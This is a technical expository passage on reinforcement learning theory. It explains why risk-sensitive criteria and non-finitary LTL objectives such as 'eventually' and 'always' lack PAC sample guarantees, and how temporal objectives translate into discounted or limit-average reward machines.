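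- If u(t) = t, the OCE is the ordinary expectation.
- If u(t) is t/τ for negative t and 0 otherwise, it is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk.
- If u(t) is −∞ for negative t and 0 otherwise, it is the worst outcome that has non-zero probability, known as the essential infimum.

Mortensen and Talebi replace the expectation in the Bellman equation with the OCE, so the attitude to risk applies again at every step. The resulting value is generally not the expectation of any function on trajectories, so it falls outside the definition of an objective used so far, and the continuity test does not apply to it.

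Learnability then depends on the domain of u, the set of t for which u(t) is finite. If u is finite everywhere, the plug-in approach has a PAC guarantee. If u is −∞ somewhere, no algorithm has one, apart from the exceptions below.

The impossibility proof needs only three states and is easiest to follow for the essential infimum. From the starting state, the agent moves with probability p to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a bad state that gives 0 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has value 9 if p is exactly 1. If p is any lower, the worst possible outcome is the bad state, so the value is 0. When p is slightly below 1, all N of a learner's samples lead to the good state with probability pᴺ, and the learner then sees exactly what it would have seen with p = 1. For δ = 0.01, it needs at least 3.9 million samples if p = 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 3.9 billion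 if p = 1 − 10⁻⁹. Since p can be arbitrarily close to 1, no fixed N is enough. For learning a policy, the proof uses two actions, one safe and one almost safe, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

Discounting makes rewards beyond the effective horizon matter as little under the essential infimum as under the expectation. But the argument about small errors in the model fails for the essential infimum, because an arbitrarily small change in P can change the value by 9. An expectation rules this out because it gives an outcome of probability 10⁻⁹ a weight of 10⁻⁹.

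The classification has two qualifications. The impossibility proof takes γ large enough for the possible losses to reach the region where u is −∞, so learning may still be possible at some smaller discount factors. The proof also excludes functions with u(t) = t for all t ≥ 0. Mortensen and Talebi show that for these functions the OCE is the expectation, whatever u does below zero, and the problem reduces to ordinary discounted reward. They add that the same three-state construction extends to the version that applies the OCE once, to the total discounted reward, instead of at every step.

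A finite utility function guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough for learning, but the number can be enormous. For conditional value at risk, the general bound is of order |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁶τ²ε²), and an earlier analysis specific to that criterion reduces the power of 1/(1 − γ) from six to four. The bound for the entropic risk measure, with u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β, is much larger because it contains the factor (e^(β/(1−γ)) − 1)². For β = 1, that factor is about 5 × 10⁸ at γ = 0.9 and about 7 × 10⁸⁶ at γ = 0.99. A sharper proof would not remove the exponential growth, because an earlier lower bound for entropic risk is also exponential in 1/(1 − γ).

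## Why does no finite sample suffice for “eventually” or “always”?

The guarantee for discounted reward depended on the discount factor γ, which limited how much small model errors could add up. An LTL objective such as F *goal* or G *up* has no discount factor, so tiny errors at each step can add up to a completely wrong value.

This shows only that one proof fails. Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no other method works, except on a small part of LTL. An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps, for some fixed number H, always determine whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Drop the item at step 2" is finitary, while "eventually reach the goal" and "always keep the pole up" are not. Several researchers had already noticed that algorithms were slow to learn such objectives, and in 2017 Littman and colleagues had described an environment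 that makes one particular objective intractable.

### Two environments that a learner cannot tell apart

The proof uses only three states, called start, goal and trap, and two actions. In environment M₁, action a₁ moves the agent from the start to the goal with probability p, and action a₂ moves it from the start to the trap with probability p. With either action, the agent otherwise stays at the start. In environment M₂, the two actions swap roles. The agent cannot leave the goal or the trap in either environment. The objective is F *goal*.

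In each environment, the best policy is to repeat the right action. Reaching the goal takes 1/p attempts on average, but F *goal* has no deadline, so the policy has value 1 however small p is. Repeating the wrong action has value 0.

No policy can do well in both environments. Both actions have the same chance of an exit, so the agent leaves the start with probability p at every step, whatever it does. It therefore leaves eventually with probability 1, and the last action before it leaves decides where it goes. If that action is a₁, the agent reaches the goal in M₁ and the trap in M₂. If it is a₂, the outcomes are reversed. Until the exit, the agent has seen nothing but the start state, so its choices follow the same distribution in both environments. Its chance of success in M₁ is exactly its chance of failure in M₂:

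V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1

The best value is 1 in both environments, so for any ε below ½, a policy can be ε-optimal in at most one of them. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives a value of ½ in each. A policy that keeps learning after deployment does no better, because the first informative event is the exit, which the agent cannot undo.

Now suppose that a learner draws N samples before it chooses a policy. Samples from the goal or the trap tell it nothing, and a sample from the start is informative only if it is an exit. Whichever actions the learner tries, it sees no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. When that happens, its data are equally likely in both environments, so the policy that it outputs has the same distribution in both. That policy can be ε-optimal in only one of them. In at least one environment, then, a learner that has seen no exit fails with probability at least ½, and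 its overall probability of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC learner has to keep this at or below δ:

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, and therefore N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 160 samples at p = 0.01, 1,609 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. For small p, it is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows in proportion to 1/p.

The bound does not depend on the permitted error ε, so it is the same for a learner that has to come within 0.49 of the best value as for one that has to come within 0.01. It does depend on the failure probability δ, and it falls to zero at δ = ½ because a learner can succeed half the time by guessing.

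Discounting removes the problem in these two environments. With the reward machine that gives a reward of 1 on entering the goal, and γ = 0.99, repeating the right action earns an average discounted return of γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). This is about 0.09 at p = 0.001 and about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. The wrong action earns 0. If the permitted error is 0.01, a learner can ignore exits rarer than about one in 10,000, because choosing the wrong action then lowers the expected return by less than 0.01. It cannot ignore them under F *goal*, because reaching the goal after ten million steps still counts as full success.

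### Why the bound cannot do without p

The PAC definition does not let N depend on p, and everything that N may depend on stays the same as p varies.

A billion samples are not enough for δ = 0.1. If p is one in a billion, a learner that draws a billion samples from the start sees no exit with probability about 0.37, so in one of the two environments it fails with probability at least 0.18. A larger N fails in the same way at a smaller p. With N fixed, the failure probability in the worse environment rises to at least ½ as p approaches zero, which is no better than guessing without any samples.

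Each environment needs only finitely many samples, but no single number is enough for all of them, because 1/p has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues define an LTL formula as learnable if the number of samples, N, grows at most polynomially. Their argument rules out any bound on N that doesn't depend on p, even one that grows faster than a polynomial.

### From one formula to all non-finitary formulas

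The same two environments show that no finite sample suffices for "always". The objective G ¬*trap* means "never enter the trap". With probability 1, the agent leaves the start and goes to either the goal or the trap, so it avoids the trap forever exactly when it reaches the goal. Every policy therefore has the same value under G ¬*trap* as under F *goal*, and the same bound applies.

Yang and colleagues generalise this by changing the labels on the states so that any non-finitary formula becomes equivalent to F *goal*. They use Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy, which sorts LTL formulas into seven classes by how their truth depends on the finite prefixes of a trajectory. Most of the examples below come from Yang and colleagues.

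| Class | When a trajectory satisfies the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps settle it, for some fixed H | X X *drop*: the arm drops the item at step 2 |
| Guarantee | Some prefix passes a test | F *goal*: the car reaches the hilltop |
| Safety | Every prefix passes a test | G *up*: the pole stays up |
| Obligation | A Boolean combination of guarantee and safety formulas holds | F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water* |
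| Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes pass a test | F G *up*: the pendulum ends up upright for good |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes pass a test | G F *check*: the monitor never stops making health checks |
| Reactivity | A Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence formulas holds | G F *a* ∧ F G *b* |

The four tests on prefixes match the four quantifiers of LTLf+ and PPLTL+. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee and a safety formula. The obligation class contains the guarantee and safety classes, persistence and recurrence each contain obligation, and reactivity is the whole of LTL. A formula's class depends on its meaning, not its syntax. For example, F *a* ∨ G ¬*a* contains two operators with no time limit, but every trajectory satisfies it, so it is finitary with H = 0.

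The proof has to show that, for every non-finitary formula, some repetitive trajectory can leave the outcome undecided for arbitrarily long. Suppose the formula accepts a sequence of labels that begins with a finite opening u and then repeats a finite block v forever. Yang and colleagues call this sequence uncommittable if there are finite blocks x and y such that, after any number of repetitions of v, switching to x and then repeating y forever makes the formula reject the sequence. For an uncommittable rejecting sequence, the outcomes are reversed, so the formula rejects u followed by v forever but accepts if the sequence switches to x and then repeats y forever, however many repetitions of v come first.

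For G *up*, the sequence in which *up* holds at every step is an uncommittable accepting sequence, because a fall can still follow any number of upright steps. For F *goal*, the sequence in which *goal* never holds is an uncommittable rejecting sequence, because the goal may still appear after any number of steps without it.

For example, the pendulum objective F G *up* accepts "up forever" and rejects "up for i steps, then down forever" for every i. If the start and goal states are labelled *up* and the trap is not, an agent that reaches the goal state produces "up forever", and an agent that falls into the trap produces "up for some number of steps, then down forever". So every policy satisfies F G *up* with the same probability that it reaches the goal state. A learner that could guarantee a near-optimal policy for F G *up* from N samples could therefore do the same for F *goal* in these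 two environments, which is impossible without knowing p.

Chains and loops replace the single states when the pieces u, v, x and y contain several labels. The start becomes a chain that spells out u, followed by a loop that spells out v. The agent can leave the loop only from its last state, so it always completes a whole number of repetitions. For an uncommittable accepting sequence, the goal region keeps repeating v, while the trap region spells out x and then repeats y. For an uncommittable rejecting sequence, the goal region spells out x and then repeats y, while the trap region repeats v. The new transitions are deterministic and identical in both environments, so sampling them gives the learner no information. The bound is therefore still log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

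The remaining step is to prove that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable sequence. Yang and colleagues use the fact that every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton, which is a finite automaton with a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often. Acceptance therefore depends on the cycle of states where the run ends up. A cycle is accepting if repeating it forever leads to acceptance, and rejecting otherwise.

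If no path leads from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting cycle, a run that enters a state on an accepting cycle can no longer end up rejecting. A finite prefix is then enough to establish that the formula is true, so the formula is a guarantee formula. Any formula outside the guarantee class therefore has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle give u, those around it give v, those on the path out give x, and those around the rejecting cycle give y. The same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" exchanged shows that any formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting sequence. A non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of these classes, so it has an uncommittable accepting or rejecting sequence.

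This argument relies only on the finite automaton, not on any other property of LTL. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise all omega-regular objectives, so the argument also covers "*p* at every even step", which LTL cannot express. It does not cover the artificial objective that is learnable although not continuous, and that gives a score of 0 only to the sequence *abaabaaab*…. An uncommittable sequence and its detours all end in a block that repeats forever, and *abaabaaab*… never reaches such a block.

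### Why finitary formulas are learnable

The other half of the theorem is that a learner can always succeed if the formula is finitary. Yang and colleagues translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton that reaches an accepting state exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. They run this automaton alongside the environment and give a reward of 1 when it first enters an accepting state and 0 at all other times. A trajectory earns a total of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the probability of satisfying the formula.

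All the reward arrives within H steps, which makes this an ordinary finite-horizon problem. ORLC, the algorithm that also appears in the proof for continuous objectives, can solve it with a number of samples of order

(|Ŝ||A|H³/ε² + |Ŝ|²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ)

up to further logarithms. Here |Ŝ| is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of automaton states. The automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But its size is fixed once the formula is, and the definition of learnability allows constants that depend on the objective. No transition probability appears in the bound.

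Yang illustrates this with the gridworld objective of reaching the flag within 15 steps without touching water in that time. The simplest construction treats the sequence of the last 15 tiles as the state, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ states on a grid of 20 tiles. An automaton needs only about 30 states, because it tracks just the number of steps so far and whether the robot has reached the flag or touched water.

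A deadline also makes F *goal* learnable in the two environments with the rare exits, because an exit that the learner is unlikely to discover is also unlikely to happen before the deadline. For example, with p = 0.001 and a deadline of 100 steps, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.095. If the permitted error is 0.1, every policy is good enough and the learner needs no samples.

The continuity test from the previous section gives the same result. F *goal* fails the test because after any prefix without the goal, the agent may still reach the goal or may never reach it. G *up* fails because any number of upright steps can be followed by a fall or by balancing forever.

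An objective can be learnable without being uniformly continuous, but an LTL objective is learnable exactly when it is uniformly continuous. Every LTL score is 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. If an LTL objective is uniformly continuous, then for ε = ½ there is some H such that any two trajectories that agree for the first H steps have the same score, so the formula is finitary by definition.

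### What fifteen algorithms did

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the number of samples that existing algorithms need depends on p. They built 15 algorithms by pairing each of five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with each of three standard learning methods. The five reward schemes included Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. The learning methods were Q-learning, double Q-learning (which keeps two sets of value estimates to reduce overestimation) and SARSA (which estimates the value of the policy that the agent is currently following).

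The main test used F *goal* in one of the two environments with rare exits. Yang and colleagues tried five values of the exit probability p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes, from 10 to 100,000. For each algorithm and each of the 105 combinations, they estimated the probability that the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of the best, repeating the training until the estimate's standard deviation was within 0.01.

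At every p, the success probability rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reach 90%. All the algorithms gave similar results. The success probability can start at 0 instead of ½ because the theorem concerns the worse of the two environments, and the test used only one.

The paper says that the number of samples needed for 90% success "grows exponentially" as p decreases, which is misleading. Each tested value of p is √10, or about 3.2, times smaller than the one before, so a requirement proportional to 1/p also grows by a factor of about 3.2 at each step. This growth is exponential in the number of steps but linear in 1/p.

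The theoretical bound grows in the same way. For 90% success, it gives about 15, 50, 160, 508 and 1,609 samples at the five values of p. The number of samples needed does not have to grow faster than this, because a learner that knows it faces one of these two environments can match the bound. It samples the start until it sees an exit, and guesses if it has not seen one after N samples.

The algorithms in the test did not have this knowledge and may have needed many more samples. Still, Yang and colleagues chose the learning rates and exploration schedules so that every algorithm converged within 100,000 samples. Even if an algorithm needed only 10 samples at p = 0.1, the number it needed rose by a factor of at most 10,000 while 1/p rose by a factor of 100. If that number had doubled every time 1/p increased by 10, it would have risen by a factor of 2⁹⁹.

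A poor choice of discount factor is unlikely to have caused the slow learning here, even though these algorithms optimise a discounted or otherwise modified version of the formula. The right action leads to some reward and the wrong one to none, so discounting ranks the two actions correctly at any γ. The learner needs the additional samples because it has to wait so long to see an exit.

A second test used F *goal* in a gridworld where each move fails with probability p and some cells trap the agent permanently. The algorithms had between 3,540 and 90,000 samples, or up to 150,000 if they had not converged by then. Yang and colleagues describe the results as similar. But p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, so every move had at least a 10% chance of succeeding, and the test provides little evidence about rare transitions.

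### A separate proof for staying safe

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives. Suppose an agent's objective is to stay safe forever. It starts in one room and can stay there or move permanently to a second room. One room is safe forever. The other leaks, so at every step there the agent enters an unsafe state with some small probability λ. The second room leaks in environment E₁, and the first leaks in E₂.

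The best value is 1 in both environments, since the agent can always choose the safe room. A near-optimal policy in E₁ must stay in the first room forever with high probability. In E₂ the same behaviour eventually leads to the unsafe state, however small λ is. So for any ε below ½, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

Alur and colleagues use the mistake-counting definition of PAC, which requires that, with high probability, at most N of the learner's successive policies fail to be ε-optimal, for some N fixed in advance. The proof shows that this definition is no easier to satisfy than a deadline, even though the learner never has to commit to a final policy.

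Suppose such an N exists for a success probability of 0.9. Each of the first 2N + 1 policies that the learner outputs is wrong for at least one of the two environments, so more than N of them are wrong for E₁ or more than N are wrong for E₂. Choose λ small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the learner sees no leak in its first 2N + 1 samples. For N = 1,000, λ = 1/20,000 is small enough.

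Until it sees a leak, the learner behaves as it would if neither room leaked. Combining the two probabilities of 0.9 therefore implies that, in a world with no leaks, the learner would make at most N mistakes by the standard of E₁ with probability at least 0.8, and likewise for E₂. These two events cannot happen together, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, which contradicts their sum of at least 1.6.

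Alur and colleagues add that the proof can be adapted to reachability objectives such as F *goal*. They show that at least one safety objective is unlearnable. The theorem of Yang and colleagues goes further by determining exactly which LTL formulas are learnable. Yang and colleagues' proof also covers learners with a generative model, while Alur and colleagues consider only learners that act and reset. Yang and colleagues say that they could adapt their proof to the mistake-counting definition.

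The two rooms also show why a nearly correct model is not enough. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is always close to the best in the real environment. Discounted reward is robust, which the plug-in approach relies on, but safety is not. Suppose the first room leaks with probability one in a billion and the second does not leak, but the learner's estimates swap these probabilities. Every estimate is within a billionth of the truth, yet staying in the first room, which is perfect according to the estimates, has value 0 in the real environment.

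### Is this only a worst case?

The theorem rules out a number of samples that is fixed in advance and sufficient in every environment. It does not specify how many samples a particular environment needs, and real environments may be much easier to learn in than those built to defeat the learner. With an exit probability of 0.1, the bound for the two environments is only about 15 samples.

Yang makes the same point about standard benchmarks. Balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum are unlearnable when written as G *up*, F *goal* and F G *up* respectively. Many algorithms still perform well on these tasks in their usual environments. In Yang's example, the theorem rules out a guarantee for balancing a pole on a planet with unknown laws of physics.

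The theorem also allows for algorithms that converge in the limit, meaning that the value of their current policy approaches the best value with probability 1 as they draw more samples. This is easy in the two environments with rare exits. A learner that keeps sampling the start will see an exit with probability 1 and will know the right action from then on. The number of samples this takes is finite, but the learner can't bound it beforehand. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges in this sense for every LTL formula.

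The hard environments are also special in that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If it could reach the goal from every state, including the trap, a policy that chose its actions at random would reach the goal with probability 1, and F *goal* would need no learning. Being able to recover does not solve the problem for "always", because an agent that enters the water and climbs out again has still violated G ¬*water*. A rare slip can therefore decide the outcome even if the agent can return to where it was.

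A learner cannot establish from its samples alone that its environment has no leak. After a million samples in a room without seeing a leak, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a leak is below about three in a million per step. A leak probability of one in a million per step is consistent with this and would still lead to failure with probability 1 over an infinite stay.

The same evidence gives more assurance if the agent will operate for only a limited time. Staying safe for T steps is a finitary objective. The probability of a leak over a million steps stays below 0.1 if the room leaks with probability at most one in ten million per step. About 30 million samples without a leak would establish this with 95% confidence. If the agent runs ten times as long, the learner needs ten times as many samples for the same assurance.

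## If a temporal objective is rewritten as reward, where does the difficulty go?

Discounted reward is learnable and most temporal formulas are not, but the impossibility theorem for LTL implies that rewriting such a formula as a reward and running a standard algorithm on it cannot give a PAC guarantee. The reward either has the wrong optimal policies in some environments, as discounted rewards do, or has the right ones but is no easier to learn than the formula, as with long-run average rewards.

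### The standard route

Alur and colleagues describe the approach behind most work in this area. The designer translates the formula into an automaton and runs it alongside the environment. Together they form a product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The designer then gives a reward whenever the automaton visits an accepting state, and applies an off-the-shelf algorithm such as Q-learning, usually with a discount factor near 1.

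The difficulty lies in the reward. The product state already includes the memory that the task requires. A robot that must fetch something and come back can choose its action from the product state alone, because the automaton's part of that state records whether the robot is on its way out or back. A learner can also sample the product without knowing any transition probabilities. It takes a step in the real environment, reads the labels of the new state and updates the automaton.

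### A slow action and a fast one

Suppose an agent has two actions at its starting state. The slow action reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The fast action reaches the goal with probability q and otherwise puts the agent in a state it can never leave. Under F *goal*, repeating the slow action has value 1 for any p above 0, and the fast action has value q, so the slow action is better whenever q is below 1.

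Now follow the recipe. The automaton has the states "waiting" and "done", and the reward is 1 on the move to "done". The fast action earns γq on average. Repeating the slow action earns γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)), as in the environments with rare exits. A failed slow step returns the agent to the same product state, so no mixture of the two actions beats the better of them. The slow action wins if p/(1 − γ(1 − p)) is greater than q, which rearranges to

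1 − γ < p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

For q = 0.9, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must exceed 9(1 − p)/p, roughly nine times the average wait for the slow action to succeed.

| p | Average wait, 1/p | 1/(1 − γ) must exceed | Cube of that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 81 | 5.3 × 10⁵ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 891 | 7.1 × 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8,991 | 7.3 × 10¹¹ |

The sample bound for discounted reward grows with the cube of the horizon, so at a fixed permitted error, each tenfold drop in p multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The bound allows for a reward at every step, which makes it looser than necessary for a reward that comes only once, but the required horizon still has no upper limit.

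A γ just above the threshold isn't enough either. At p = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the slow action scores 0.909 and the fast one 0.899. A learner with a permitted error of 0.01 may return either, even though the fast action's chance of reaching the goal is 0.1 below the best.

Someone who knew p could compute a safe γ, but the learner doesn't know p, and every γ fixed in advance is wrong for some environments. If q = 0.9, for example, γ = 0.999 is wrong whenever p is below about 0.009.

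Adding a penalty for the trap only moves the problem to safer gambles. With a penalty of 10, the fast action at q = 0.9 has a negative expected score, so the slow action scores higher for every p above 0. But at q = 0.99 the fast action has an expected score of about 0.89, which is again higher than the slow action's once p is small enough.

### Why no choice of discounted rewards works

Alur and colleagues prove that, for the objective "reach *b*", every discounted reward machine has the wrong optimal policies for some transition probabilities. Their theorem rests on the same dilemma. In their environment, the fast action takes the agent to the goal with some probability and otherwise fails. The slow action takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with some probability at each step.

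Suppose a reward machine and a discount factor γ gave the right optimal policies for all probabilities. First, if the fast action always succeeds and the agent can never leave the waiting state, only the fast action is right. The machine must therefore score "straight to the goal" above "wait forever" by some gap g.

If the waiting state now releases the agent with a tiny probability at each step, the slow action reaches the goal with probability 1, but so late that discounting shrinks the effect on its expected score to less than g/4. If the fast action also fails with a probability small enough to lower its expected score by less than g/4, it still has the higher score, but it is now the wrong choice because only the slow action is certain to reach the goal. The machine's design fixes g, and for any such g, some environment is slow enough to make the wrong action score higher. Alur and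 colleagues note that a small change to the proof covers safety objectives.

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

That theorem translates only the objective and leaves the environment unchanged. Alur and colleagues also define a wider class of translations, *step-wise sampling-based reductions*, which may change both. Such a reduction takes the states, actions, labels and formula, and returns a new environment, an objective for it, and a rule that turns policies for the new environment into policies for the old one. It cannot use the transition probabilities, but a simulator of the old environment must be enough to simulate the new one. At each step, the new environment either makes its own move, with a known probability, or samples one transition of the old environment and updates any extra state it keeps. The reduction preserves optimality if the rule turns every optimal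 policy for the new task into an optimal policy for the old one.

The product MDP is the simplest example. Another example replaces several discount factors with one. If some states discount by 0.9 and others by 0.99, the new environment discounts by 0.99 everywhere, but at each step in a 0.9 state it ends the run with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or 1/11. Once the rewards are rescaled, every policy has the same value as before.

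This extra freedom is useful for objectives such as G F *b* ("*b* infinitely often"), where rewarding accepting steps can fail in a new way. Suppose a careful option produces *b* at every thousandth step forever, while a gamble produces *b* at every step with probability 0.9 and never with probability 0.1. The careful option satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the gamble with probability 0.9. A fixed reward for each accepting step favours the gamble at every γ, because the total reward depends on how often *b* occurs. Raising γ doesn't change this preference, since the reward per step tends to 0.9 for the gamble and 0.001 for the careful option.

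Hahn and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this fixed-reward scheme does not always preserve optimality. Their alternative adds a final state to the product. After each visit to an accepting state, the run moves to the final state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching it. A trajectory with infinitely many accepting visits reaches the final state with probability 1, and one with only n visits reaches it with probability 1 − λⁿ. So λ has to be high. Even at λ = 0.99, a trajectory that makes 500 accepting visits and then never makes another scores 0.993.

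Under Bozkurt and colleagues' objective with two discount factors, the gamble also gains no advantage from earning rewards more often, because the rewards never add up to more than 1. With γ₁ = 0.99, the gamble scores about 0.9. The careful option scores 0.50 if γ₂ = 0.99999 and 0.91 if γ₂ = 0.999999, so only the second value correctly favors the careful option. If *b* came every ten thousand steps instead, γ₂ would have to be even closer to 1.

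Alur and colleagues restate the guarantees for both schemes in one form. For every environment and formula, there is a parameter value, dependent on the transition probabilities, beyond which every optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula. They say the usual heuristic for λ is to pick a large default. Yang and colleagues proved that Bozkurt's objective is learnable for each fixed pair of discount factors, so all the difficulty in this scheme lies in choosing those factors.

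### Near-optimal policies

A learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so Alur and colleagues require more of a reduction than preserving optimal policies. They call a reduction *robust* if, for every ε, there is an ε′ such that every ε′-optimal policy for the new task is ε-optimal for the original one. This definition is permissive because ε′ may depend on the unknown transition probabilities, which a PAC guarantee could not allow. Even so, no step-wise reduction from safety or reachability objectives to discounted reward is robust.

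The counterexample for safety uses two almost identical environments. In both, an agent must stay safe forever and can either wait in a room or leave through a door. In environment M, the room is safe and the door always leads to failure. In environment M′, waiting in the room leads to failure with a tiny probability λ′ at each step, and the door leads to a permanently safe place with probability λ′ and to failure otherwise.

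Waiting forever has value 1 in M and 0 in M′. Leaving at once has value 0 in M and λ′ in M′. So however small λ′ is, the best policy for M′ leaves immediately, and that policy has the lowest possible value in M.

Suppose a robust reduction to discounted reward existed. M and M′ share their states, actions, labels and objective, so the reduction receives the same input for both and builds their new versions in the same way. The transition probabilities of the new versions therefore differ by at most λ′. Small differences in transition probabilities change discounted values only slightly, so if λ′ is small enough, the best policy for the new version of M′ is ε′-optimal for the new version of M. By robustness, the corresponding policy for the original environment is ε-optimal in M. The reduction also preserves optimality, so the same policy is optimal in M′. That policy leaves through the door,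 so its value in M is 0, which contradicts its ε-optimality there.

The proof uses only one property of discounted reward, its tolerance of small model errors. The theorem therefore holds for any target objective with that property, provided that optimal policies for it exist. A robust reduction has to end in an objective that is as sensitive to tiny probabilities as the original. (The theorem covers reductions that take at most a bounded number of real steps for each step of the new environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether an unbounded number would help, and observed that such a simulator might take arbitrarily long over a single step.)

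### Rewriting as average reward

Limit-average reward is sensitive in this way. It is also unaffected by delay, which caused the problem in the slow-or-fast example. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in "done", the slow action averages 1 and the fast one averages 0.9 for every p above 0.

Rewards on the environment's own transitions are not enough, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At its starting point, the car can stay put or drive to the station, and from the station it drives straight back. A car that makes one trip and then stays put forever satisfies the objective, while a car that never moves does not. Both eventually repeat the same "stay put" transition forever and so have the same average reward, which means no such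 reward function can make the first optimal without also making the second optimal. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, because nothing in this example is random or unknown.

A reward machine solves this case by counting visits. But Alur and colleagues proved that a machine whose only input is labels cannot handle G F *b*. In the earlier example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every *b* yields an average of 0.001 for the careful option and 0.9 for the gamble. A machine with more memory could keep giving reward for, say, 2,000 steps after each *b*. That would fix the problem in this environment but fail in one where *b* comes every million steps.

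The general proof uses loops in the machine. Any loop that reads *b* at every step must have a higher average reward than any loop that never reads *b*, since otherwise the machine would fail in an environment that offers only those two options. The machine has finitely many such loops, so there is a smallest difference between their averages. An environment can then follow a loop without *b* for so long between occurrences of *b* that the overall average differs from that loop's average by less than this smallest difference.

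### How the exact translation works

Le and colleagues prove that for every omega-regular objective, and so for every LTL objective, there is a limit-average reward machine whose optimal policies are also optimal for the objective, if the machine can read the environment's states and actions. This answers the first open problem on Alur and colleagues' list.

The construction starts by taking the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton for the objective. It relies on *end components*, which are sets of product states, together with some permitted actions in each, within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. With probability 1, the states and actions that a trajectory repeats forever form an end component. The component is accepting if repeating all of its states and actions forever satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition.

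Suppose for the moment that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Giving a reward of 1 on every step inside an accepting end component can fail to enforce the objective, as Le and colleagues show using a two-state environment. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, and from the second it always returns to the first. The objective is to visit the second state infinitely often. The two states together form an accepting end component, so an agent that stays in the first state forever also collects 1 at every step, even though it never meets the objective.

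Their remedy is to use only *simple* accepting components, which permit exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows those actions must keep visiting every state in the component. Every accepting component contains a simple one. The machine tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 on each step inside one of a chosen list of simple components. If the agent takes a different action there, the machine moves to a dead state and gives 0 from then on. In the two-state environment, the permitted action in the first state is to go to the second, so an agent that stays put loses all later reward. This version needs only one more state than the automaton.

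If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every product transition seen so far. At each step it computes the simple accepting components of the environment as known at that point and gives reward based on them. A wrong action stops the reward, but discovering a new transition restarts it, because the earlier components may have been incorrect.

With probability 1, the machine eventually stops giving reward for a component that does not really exist. An agent that stays in a component forever takes each of its permitted actions infinitely often, so every possible outcome of those actions eventually occurs, including any hidden exit.

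The result for label-only machines still holds. Such a machine has to be the same for all environments, however many states they have. The machine that Le and colleagues build depends on the set of states, so in an environment that takes a million steps to reach *b*, it has enough memory to record the entire circuit. Its size grows exponentially, because it has one machine state for every possible record of past transitions.

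### An exact translation without a learning guarantee

The new reward and the original objective define different functions on trajectories. In the two-state environment, an agent that alternates between staying put and visiting the second state satisfies the objective, but its average reward is 0. Le and colleagues prove the weaker result that no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the objective, and that the best values of the two are equal. The translation is therefore robust without loss, meaning that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the objective with a probability within ε of the best.

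Even so, the translation gives no PAC guarantee, because limit-average reward can't be PAC-learned without assumptions about the environment. The unlearnable averaging machine for F *goal* was an example. Alur and colleagues reach the same conclusion from safety objectives.

The difficulty is now that the translation is right about infinite trajectories, while the learner only ever sees finite ones. Suppose a room leaks with probability one in a billion at each step. Until the first leak, the machine has recorded only that waiting in the room leads back to the room, and it gives a reward of 1 at every step. This lasts a billion steps on average, and then the reward is 0 forever. The average over the infinite trajectory is correctly 0, but the first million rewards are almost certain to look exactly like those from a room that never leaks.

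Learning in the limit, another of the open problems, is still possible. Le and colleagues repeatedly run a PAC algorithm for discounted reward. In round k, they set the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/k, the permitted error to 1/k and the failure probability to 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The product has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a positive gap between the best average reward and the next best. Once γ is close enough to 1, discounted values multiplied by 1 − γ differ from average rewards by much less than this gap, so any nearly optimal discounted policy has the best average reward. From some round onwards, every successful round therefore returns an optimal policy.

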